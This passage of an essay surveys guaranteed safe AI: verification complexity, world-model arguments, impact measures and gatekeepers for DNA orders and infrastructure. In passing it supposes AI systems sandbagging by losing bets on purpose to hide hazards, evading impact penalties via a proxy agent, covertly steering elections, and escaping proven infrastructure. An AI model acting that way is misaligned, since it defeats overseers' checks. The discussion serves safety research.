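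The theorem does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Soltanalian notes that fast methods may still exist for special kinds of network, including those with a fixed number of inputs and those whose training leaves a wide margin.

### AI provers and the length of proofs

Hard proofs are less of an obstacle than they were. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models proved the 1859 conjecture in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If AI systems can do this, they might also prove that a controller is safe where existing verification programs fail, and the gatekeeper would only have to check the proof.

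Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety for a human or AI to find, whatever form the proofs take. A short proof is one that a computer can check quickly and whose length grows only as a power of the network's size. If every safe network had one, exact verification would belong to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have such proofs. Because exact verification is coNP-complete, every other question in coNP would then belong to NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

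A long proof may still be feasible. The cells for the horizontal collision avoidance system amount to a proof with tens of millions of cases, which a computer could complete. The theorem describes how proof length grows for the worst networks and doesn't give the length for any particular network. AI provers help most where a short proof exists but is hard to find, such as an invariant or a better version of the certificate for the Lorenz system, and they could make local refinement unnecessary there. They help less where every proof is a long list of cases, because even a better prover has to write out every case.

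A checked proof must also be a proof of the right statement. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about a large release of AI-written mathematics, points out that a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean can lead the computer to verify a different theorem. The same kind of mistake in translating a safety specification could get a dangerous plan approved.

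### Whether the assumptions are still open

Three of these results rest on unproved assumptions, and AI has been settling open problems quickly.

| Assumption | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| NP and coNP differ | Some safe networks have no short proof of safety |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | The exponent of the cost grows with the number of inputs |
| NP is not contained in BPP | Noise in the weights does not make every network easy to verify |

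Proving any of the three assumptions would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes that question as still open on 3 December 2026, so all three assumptions remain unproved. Refuting one of them would not necessarily settle P versus NP. But Froese and colleagues still relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September, and Soltanalian called the assumption about BPP standard in July.

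AI's recent results in this area support the belief that the problems we think are hard really are hard. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the solution even slightly better than current methods do (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP about computing with additions and multiplications. Both proofs give lower bounds that grow faster than any power of the problem's size but more slowly than an exponential (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

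Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be resolved. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", while Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect an answer from AI soon. A public project has set AI agents to work on the question. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports the project's totals after about twenty hours and sees no sign in them that an answer is closer.

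If P equals NP, neural networks can be verified exactly in time polynomial in the network's size. But the polynomial's degree might be very large, and Basu and Sabin note that a proof that P equals NP need not provide a practical method. A proof that P differs from NP would not by itself establish any of the three assumptions in the table.

### Impossibility claims about safe AI

Several authors have drawn much broader conclusions from results of this kind. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe, highly capable AI faces five mathematical barriers, one of which is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. This claim applies to architectures that can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and to a verifier that has to judge every policy such an architecture can represent. Under those definitions, the claim agrees with the results for ReLU networks,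 and a verifier can still approve some policies and refuse the rest.

Another of Yao's barriers is that perfectly safe policies have zero volume in the space of all policies. This is an obstacle to finding a safe policy by random choice, but not necessarily to designing one. For example, controllers that shut the inlet completely whenever a tank is full also have zero volume among all controllers, because any leak disqualifies them, yet an engineer can write one in a line of code.

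Yao's central, informal argument is that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching a system to be safe would take examples that only such a list could supply. Yao confuses the rules for doing a task with the specification of what must not happen. Nobody could write out by hand everything the collision avoidance networks do, but "the aircraft never collide" is a short specification, and Julian and Kochenderfer proved it under their assumptions without listing the networks' rules.

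In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides whether any given program behaves safely. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm. He adds that restricting the verifier to finite systems does not help if it must cover all of them, because no algorithm can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. He concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast at once. Guaranteed safe AI already gives up completeness, since a sound verifier may reject safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a verifier can check a single fixed, finite system, though this may take too long.

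His second main result is that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next modification. A gatekeeper could allow only modifications that come with a checked proof. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, so this part of the dispute is about whether a system under them still counts as generally intelligent. He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a generally intelligent system would need general intelligence too, and would be just as unverifiable. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a small, fixed program.

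In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system cannot be accurate in the sense above, trusted, and human-level all at once. Trusted means that people assume the system is accurate, and human-level means that it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The proof again uses a program that refers to the system, and a version of it applies to deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They stress that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A gatekeeper needs to be accurate and trusted but does not have to match humans on every problem, so the theorem is compatible with guaranteed safe AI.

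*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof, as part of ongoing work, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. It also argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. The second claim is more serious for guaranteed safe AI, because a faster verifier would not fix an incomplete specification. Young proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. The water valve that limited the inflow to a chain of tanks is an example. A verifier can use such a limit as a simple, reliable part of its world model.

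### Typical instances and verifiable design

A sound verifier that may refuse to answer avoids all these impossibility theorems, but it is useful only if it does not refuse too often. Worst-case theorems cannot be used to predict how often it will refuse, so competitions are better evidence. Eleven teams entered *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* in July. A program earned 10 points for each correct answer, nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The benchmarks included both small controllers and large image classifiers. Researchers can test programs on such networks, which shows that typical problems are far from the worst case.

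But the problems are not a random sample of what a gatekeeper would face. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Many checks test only whether a network gives the same answer for all inputs very close to a given one. Over such a small range, most neurons often stay either on or off, so there are few regions to examine. Closed-loop checks cover a much wider range of inputs.

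Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a network running on a computer rounds its results. In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let such a counterexample overrule a proof, though according to the competition report, cases extremely close to a threshold still depend on numerical details. A gatekeeper that relies on exact arithmetic therefore needs a margin for rounding, or its bound may not hold for the network as it runs.

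Engineers can also avoid hard instances by design. If a network's weights guarantee that its output never falls when any input rises, the highest output occurs where all inputs are at their upper limits. The verifier can then find that output with a single evaluation, however many inputs the network has. Engineers can also train a network so that few neurons switch on or off within the range of interest. With 20 such neurons, the verifier has at most about a million combinations to examine, regardless of the network's total size. Gumbau Mezquita cites a proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems from components that always halt, which makes them decidable.

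These restrictions may reduce what a system can do, and they apply only to the parts that engineers design. A gatekeeper can be set to accept only controllers that are easy to verify, but it cannot select the customers who receive the controller's messages or the river that receives its waste water. If an accurate model of these surroundings is hard to verify, any simpler model used instead must still be a sound overapproximation.

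## The argument that checks on open-ended actions need a global model

A gatekeeper for a single waterworks needs a model of the pipes, the river and the customers. A gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI agent has no such natural limit, because users might ask the agent to plan a marketing campaign in the morning and reorganise a warehouse in the afternoon. This suggests an argument that local refinement must fail for open-ended agents:

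1. An open-ended agent may receive any goal, and it chooses from a vast range of actions.
2. A check must bound the harm from whichever action the agent proposes.
3. As the range of decisions widens, the parts of the world that matter grow toward the whole.
4. Nobody can model those parts cheaply.

So the check needs a global model, or it returns a vacuous bound.

Dickson defends much of this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI all involve complex surroundings, including people, and doubts that anyone could prove much about the results without modeling those surroundings precisely. Developers can't tell in advance whose minds to model, because they don't know who will read an AI system's answer.

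### Coverage and detail

Premise 1 describes a choice by developers, who could restrict what the agent does. Premise 2 is slightly too strong, because a sound verifier may reject actions and needs a useful bound only for those it approves.

The harder part of premise 2 is that harm can happen anywhere. In the online discussion of Dickson's essay, one programmer pointed out that proving a program does what its author wants requires a model of the program. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database seems to require a model of every database it might reach.

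Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this burden by requiring the world model to cover every relevant future effect. But a model can sometimes cover something without describing it in detail. If an agent works on a computer with no outside connection, stating that fact covers every database in the world. The argument therefore depends on whether a check needs detail everywhere, and premise 3 is the reason to think it does.

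### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise version of premise 3. They ask when a wrong model is as good as the true one for a given purpose. The purpose consists of a set of policies and a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$, a model predicts

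$$T_\pi[v](s)=E\big[r(s,a)+\alpha\,v(s')\big],$$

the expected reward $r$ for one step from state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same prediction for every policy and function in the two sets. Without the reward and the discount, this is the calculation that a verifier repeats to find the probability of harm.

Suppose a tank can be dry, normal or flooded, and its valve can be open or closed. For each of the six combinations of state and valve setting, a complete model gives the probabilities of the three possible next states. Two of those probabilities determine the third, so the model has 12 free numbers.

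| Policies | Questions about the next state | Constraints on the model | Numbers still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | Flooded? | 3 | 9 |
| Always open, always closed | Flooded? | 6 | 6 |
| Always open | Flooded? Dry? | 6 | 6 |
| Always open, always closed | Flooded? Dry? | 12 | 0 |

With both policies and both questions, only the true model remains. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of adequate models with dimension at most

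$$S\,(SA-mk).$$

This reaches zero when $m=A$ and $k=S$. The formula does not include the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. With that constraint, the tank needs only two questions instead of three.

The set of adequate models can therefore shrink to the true one long before anybody has considered every possible policy, which supports premise 3. However, a policy or function that combines earlier ones does not shrink the set further. For example, someone who also wants to know whether the tank will be "flooded or dry" can add the two existing answers. A wider range of goals requires a better model only if the new goals depend on something the old ones did not.

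A check also differs from an agent in that its safety specification can stay the same, while the agent's goal changes with every user. If only flooding counts as harm, a one-step-ahead check leaves at least half of the tank model unconstrained, whatever the agent's goal.

Over a longer horizon, a model may need to distinguish more states. If a dry tank and a normal tank differ in how likely they are to flood, the risk of a flood within two steps depends on which state the tank is in after the first. If they are equally likely to flood at every later step, the distinction never matters. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if all the functions that arise during planning are combinations of a few basic ones, a model that is right about those few gives the same solution as the true model. They construct an example in which the functions become such combinations and remain so as planning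 continues.

In experiments on small control tasks, models with limited capacity led to better policies when trained for their intended use than when trained to predict every transition. This is evidence that detail is often unnecessary, but the models had no sound error bounds, so it is not evidence that a verifier could rely on them.

### What competent agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about the agent itself. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, and that succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability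 $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. To learn how often a valve sticks, we ask the agent to achieve either of two goals: press a green button first and then have the valve stick at most ten times in the next hundred turns, or press a red button first and then have it stick more than ten times. The agent can't influence the sticking, so its choice of button shows which outcome is more likely. By repeating this with other numbers in place of ten, we can find the typical number of times the valve sticks, and thus the probability that it sticks.

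Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that goals offering two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise.

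The theorem supports premise 3 for agents, but it does not apply to a checker, which doesn't have to succeed at any goals and can often approve or reject an action without knowing most transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the very next state even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that an agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes.

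The theorem also counts against premise 4. If a highly competent general agent exists, the work of building an accurate world model has already been done, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting that model to check the agent's plans. This is promising, but the extracted model could miss a rare hazard altogether, which is a serious limitation for safety. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem allows an error of 0.47 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. The method also assumes that the agent tries to win the bets, but an agent could hide a hazard by losing some on purpose.

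Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents can't be reliably competent at long tasks in domains where nobody can learn the dynamics. This reduces the danger of elaborate harmful plans there, but an agent can still do a great deal of accidental damage without understanding the domain.

### The selection argument

An agent that searches for the best action tends to pick actions that the model overrates, so an error in any part of the model can affect its choice.

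Suppose every available action has a true risk of 2%, twice the 1% threshold, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A single action has a 2.3% chance of passing the check. If the agent can search through 100 actions, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions, but the problem is worse if it does or if people are trying to misuse it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

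Sound bounds prevent this, because a sound bound that is too loose only causes unnecessary refusals. The selection argument therefore applies only to unsound models, but any model of an open world may be unsound somewhere. An error that never affects ordinary actions could stay harmless for decades until an optimiser finds it. If engineers then correct it, the agent's next choice may depend on a different error, so correcting them one at a time could take as many rounds as there are errors.

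Random error is fairly easy to control. A verifier can test each action with new simulated runs after the agent proposes it. A single proposal needs 299 harmless runs, as for any fixed policy. If the agent may submit up to 1,000 proposals, about three times as many runs for each (986, all harmless) keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5%. But every run uses the same simulator, and no number of runs will reveal a hazard that the simulator omits.

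Another remedy is to limit the agent's choices. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A weaker version limits the number of bits in the system's choice. With three bits, the agent in the example could choose among eight actions, and the chance that a dangerous one passes would fall from 90% to 17%. However, few open-ended tasks have a unique solution, and proving uniqueness may be harder than proving safety.

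### The cost of the parts that matter

Premise 4 is convincing if the check needs precise predictions about people. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce more than a million petabytes, and the map alone would not be enough to predict what the person will do.

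Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is more optimistic. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, he argued that physicists already have a complete theory of the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. A critic replied that engineers cannot derive most of those models from the fundamental laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and rely on experiments to choose them. Even if the laws are complete, knowing them does not give a verifier a model that it has enough compute to run.

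Omohundro also noted that we can use conservation of energy to bound what a system does arbitrarily far into the future without simulating it, much like the certificate for the Lorenz system. But we know of no such laws for people or institutions.

Ammann replies that many problems need a model at only one level of abstraction, without all the small-scale processes. The example is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the robot's designers approximated it with three extra springs. This shows how crude a useful abstraction can be, but nobody has certified its error, so it is not a sound overapproximation. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable for human behaviour when the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless averages over many people are reliable.

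### Adding detail on demand

A verifier checks one proposed action at a time, so it could refine only the parts of the world model that the action affects.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parts, and each proposal requires detail in five of them, chosen at random. After 1,000 proposals, engineers will have refined about 39% of the parts, and after 10,000 proposals more than 99%. The model does become global, but no single check requires more than five refinements. For a single proposal, $\rho$ is at most 0.0005 if refining each part takes the same amount of work. The range of actions that an agent might take over its lifetime can therefore be very large without any one check requiring much work.

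This is a good reply when a coarse model can already show which five parts matter. To ignore the other 9,995 safely, the verifier needs a sound reason to think that the action won't cause harm through them, such as that a computer is isolated or a valve is closed. If the coarse model allows any part to influence any other, the verifier has to start by considering them all, and finding the relevant five may take as much work as global modeling. Some proposals, like plan B with its 65 districts, also require detail in most of the relevant parts, however well the verifier searches.

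Detail may also take too long to get. A verifier can divide a cell in milliseconds, but finding out how a new chemical affects a river could take years of experiments.

### Restricting the permitted actions

Developers can reject premise 1 by building many narrow systems instead of one that does everything. Ammann recommends this for electrical grids, supply chains and similar domains with a solid scientific basis. Each system would have its own specification of which states are acceptable, and only the process for producing the systems would be general. Ammann does not expect guaranteed safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety.

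In value-equivalence terms, a restriction shrinks the set of policies the model must evaluate correctly, so the model has to be accurate about less. If the tank's valve must always stay open, the model doesn't need to predict what happens when it is closed.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that the restrictions would last. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that narrow software will lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that users can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a program carry out the answer.

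The loop gets around restrictions on the tool's intended use, but not necessarily restrictions on which actions the surrounding system will carry out. An invariant such as the rule against overdrawing an account holds however many times the loop runs. The competitive pressure is harder to address, because a verifier protects nobody if users switch to an agent without one.

### Impact measures and the butterfly effect

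Another objection is that the check should consider only the harm that the action adds. Suppose a city has a 5% chance of a disastrous storm in the next year. A verifier with a 1% threshold for any disaster in the city would reject every action, including doing nothing. It would be better to compare the probability of harm if the agent acts with the probability if it doesn't.

Researchers studied such comparisons in earlier work on AI systems that avoid changing the world more than their task requires. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), the agent maximises $u-\mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ sets its weight. The baseline is a world in which nobody switched the agent on.

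Every action eventually changes almost everything. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. If an impact measure counts all such effects, every action has an enormous impact, and the measure can't be used to distinguish making tea from starting a war.

The usual answer is to count only predictable changes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the breakfast should count as low impact. Similarly, lifting a finger may change which storms hit the city in later decades without making storms any more likely.

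To turn this into a measure, Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a very large number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices in Shanghai. If $X$ means that the AI system was switched on, $\neg X$ that it was not, and $V$ is a possible set of values for all these quantities, the penalty is

$$R=\max_V\big|P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

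They call this approach "twenty billion questions", and they hope that no AI system could gain great power without noticeably changing some of the answers. The choice of questions still matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an action slightly shifts the Earth and, over a billion years, changes the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the amount of mass moved, this action would have a greater impact than killing everyone on Earth.

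Other measures compare what the agent could achieve, rather than what happens. Attainable utility measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and relative reachability measures how many states the action makes unreachable. Whether a storm comes on Tuesday or Wednesday may hardly affect either. However, Naiff and Goel report that an agent can evade a penalty on gaining power by building a second agent that gains the power instead.

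A harder problem is that an AI system might cause butterfly effects on purpose. If it could work out which small action leads to Alice's victory, it could steer the election while appearing only to make breakfast. AI Impacts argues that chaos limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict. Any effect the system can predict would count as impact under its own probabilities, but a verifier with a weaker model would see no predictable change. The measure is therefore safest when it uses the probabilities of the best available predictor, which may be the very system the verifier is meant to check. One commenter on impact measures hopes that researchers could instead inspect a system's internals to see whether it is optimising for something it should ignore.

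The comparison also needs a definition of doing nothing, and Naiff and Goel find faults in three common ones:

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent has a reason to prevent all change, including changes by other people |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo its earlier effects, even after people have come to rely on them |
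| The world if the agent stops acting now | A self-driving car that stops steering in a bend will crash |

Suppose a verifier's interval model puts the city's storm risk between 4% and 6% whether or not the agent acts. Subtracting the lower limit without the action from the upper limit with it gives a possible increase of two percentage points, above the 1% threshold. To get a tighter bound, the verifier needs an argument that the action leaves the risk nearly unchanged, whatever that risk is. When such an argument exists, as in a noisy system where the effects of small disturbances soon fade, the check becomes much easier because it requires only a bound on how much the action could affect the probability of storms, not an accurate forecast of them.

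Measuring harm against inaction thus removes background risk and unpredictable side effects from the calculation, but it still needs a world model, which Naiff and Goel list as one of the three things any impact measure needs. A measure with twenty billion questions also has to cover most of the world, though only coarsely.

### Proof in an open world

Some critics doubt that any world model could be sound outside a closed system. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in an online comment that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Such a proof would have to account perfectly for everything the system doesn't know, which Dietterich considers impossible. Cars, for example, encounter toddlers, kangaroos and newly invented vehicles. Software can detect novelty only if its internal description of the world separates new things from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes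 nobody can guarantee that it does.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that, in guaranteed safe AI, a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort examining specific threats directly, although he supports formal verification as one method among several.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect them. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with new data and switch to a cautious backup if they diverge. Omohundro proposes that, instead of modeling the whole world, engineers change it by building computers and other infrastructure whose safety can be proved. This infrastructure would refuse any request from an AI system that came without a proof that the request followed the rules.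 The model would then have to cover only what the infrastructure will accept, rather than everything the AI system might do. Another participant objected that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment outside such infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and expected the greatest danger in the period before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure.

The two sides partly agree. Dietterich was commenting on a post about designing cars that provably don't cause accidents. The post's author agreed that safety in an open world is unprovable in general, but maintained that the narrower claim about cars could still hold. Dietterich then proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author renamed the post accordingly. Dietterich (2025), *Can We Make Machine Learning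 Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treats safety as continual redesign, in which engineers keep looking for anomalies and near misses and adapt the system to them.

Dietterich is right that no proof can establish its own assumptions about the world. His objection differs from the four-premise argument, which concerns what a tight bound requires, but the two reinforce each other. Engineers can keep a bound sound by allowing for unknown events, but the more they allow for, the looser it becomes. If they leave those events out, the bound may be tight but false. Restrictions, monitoring and backups help because they limit the harm from events that nobody has modeled yet.

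### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on premise 3, that the parts of the world that matter grow toward the whole. The effort of modeling in premise 4 is decisive only for parts that need detail, and a wide range of goals does not by itself add more such parts. A specification that names a few physical limits may require little detail even for a very capable agent, while one that forbids serious harm of any kind to anyone could require modeling much of human society in detail. Nobody has yet measured how many independent features of the world such a broad specification depends on.

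## Contested cases: DNA orders, messages to people, infrastructure and computer agents

How much of the world a check depends on is easier to judge for one particular use of AI than for AI actions in general. It varies greatly among the several uses that critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI have debated in detail.

### DNA orders

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence that a customer sends in. A gatekeeper would have to refuse any order that could cause serious harm, and Dickson doubts that anyone could prove much about this. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. The body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, while one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

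Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the gatekeeper does not need such a prediction. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so it is enough to check whether the virus's proteins could get it through the surface of a cell. If they could not, the gatekeeper does not need to model the immune system or the course of the disease. The uncertainty is localized because every infection requires this step.

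The check is deliberately conservative. Some gene therapies also work by entering human cells, and Ammann accepts that the gatekeeper would refuse some useful ones. To reduce these refusals, she suggests building a stock of antibodies against the proteins the check flags, and refusing only the orders for which nobody can find an antibody. She describes this as beyond current capabilities.

Even the basic check needs a sound model of how proteins interact at the cell surface, since missing a single route into the cell would defeat the check. The check also leaves out every harm that does not depend on a virus infecting people, such as damage to crops. Dickson mentions DNA inserted into human cells with gene-editing tools, which bypasses the entry step.

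Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which the machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper would compare the text of each ordered sequence with the list and need no knowledge of biology. The board would still have to judge whether each sequence is harmful, but only once per sequence instead of once per order. This approach assumes that the board judges correctly, and it blocks all new sequences, including harmless ones, until the board has reviewed them.

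It also assumes that nobody can get around the gatekeeper, and Omohundro treats preventing this as the real engineering problem. Dickson objects that a customer with a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches the proof and is free of hidden defects or backdoors. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. The decisive uncertainty would then be about the hardware, which, unlike the human body, engineers can design to be checked.

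The two proposals could work together. The board could approve the therapies that the cell-entry check would reject, and the check could help screen sequences the board has not yet seen.

### Messages to people

A message can cause harm without passing through a single step like cell entry, and Dickson's objection that developers cannot say whose minds to model applies fully here. The specification is also a problem, because checking whether each statement is true would miss some misinformation. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

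In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asked how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another participant sketched a reply based on Ammann's idea of limiting each of the system's answers to one bit. The proposal was to assume that fewer than $N$ bits can never do psychological harm and to let people use the system no more than $N$ times, which requires no model of anyone's mind.

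The same participant listed several weaknesses. Nobody knows a safe value of $N$. The time or energy the system takes to answer could carry extra information. A thousand bits in a minute may also be more dangerous than a thousand bits in a year. The limit covers only manipulation through the answer itself, so a correct "yes" can still help someone carry out a harmful plan.

Such a limit rules out ordinary conversation. Written English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 100-word reply conveys about 500 bits. The critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems could give only answers that are provably correct and unique. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for open-ended chat and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

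Research on predicting individual lives supports that concession. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and other sociologists reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on about 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. The data included nearly 13,000 variables, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did only slightly worse.

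Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had been wrong. Some of the error came from events after the data ended or from things the survey had never measured, and some came from having too few families to learn complicated patterns from. Better surveys and more families would reduce part of this error, but neither local refinement nor global modeling can reduce the part caused by later events, because a survey of nine-year-olds can't record what happens to them at 14.

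Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Suppose 6% of families suffer some setback each year, independently of one another. Among 1,000 families, the number affected will usually be between 45 and 75, even if nobody can predict which ones. A specification about the total could therefore have a useful bound. As with the ten pumps in heavy rain, the bound fails if a shared cause such as a recession affects many families at once. The Challenge tested forecasts of people's lives, but not of how a message would change them.

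### Grids, supply chains and code

The domains Ammann recommends include electrical grids and supply chains. A grid has several features that help localize uncertainty. Engineers know the rated limit of each line, and the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. Total household demand is much more predictable than the demand of any one household. If only a few lines ever come close to their limits, a verifier can concentrate on them. But on a very cold evening, demand rises everywhere, and many lines may approach their limits together.

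Modelling such a system still takes a lot of work. Ammann's programme funds a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved.

Software is easier to model than a river in one important respect, because the code already describes exactly what the program does and nobody has to measure it. According to Ammann, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose test systems included a crewed helicopter. In the past, the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with program size, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

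A proof about code covers only the code. Dickson cites the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Even perfect software would leave the other 80% of the risk, including physical failures during landing.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up to broad protection, because a hostile person or AI system can do less damage if power grids and software are secure. This is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but securing these targets doesn't make the actions of a general-purpose agent any easier to check.

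Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can give useful bounds, and says he would love to see a demonstration. One supporter replied that the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests.

### ARIA's change of plan

Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA changed what those projects would test. It had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its modelling and proof tools, but dropped this part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

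Ammann's programme then made cybersecurity the main focus of its applied work and cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. The original aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI to users than a general chat interface. That plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk models openly available, but the programme concluded that this had turned out to be wrong. It also judged that guaranteed tools were needed soonest in cybersecurity.

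Dalrymple also gave the practical reason that results come back much faster in information technology. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

These reasons do not include grids or supply chains proving too hard to model, and Ammann keeps both among the domains for later work. The changes are therefore not evidence that uncertainty in these systems is spread out. But evidence either way will take longer to arrive, because the cancelled round could have provided some of the tests that sceptics want. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027.

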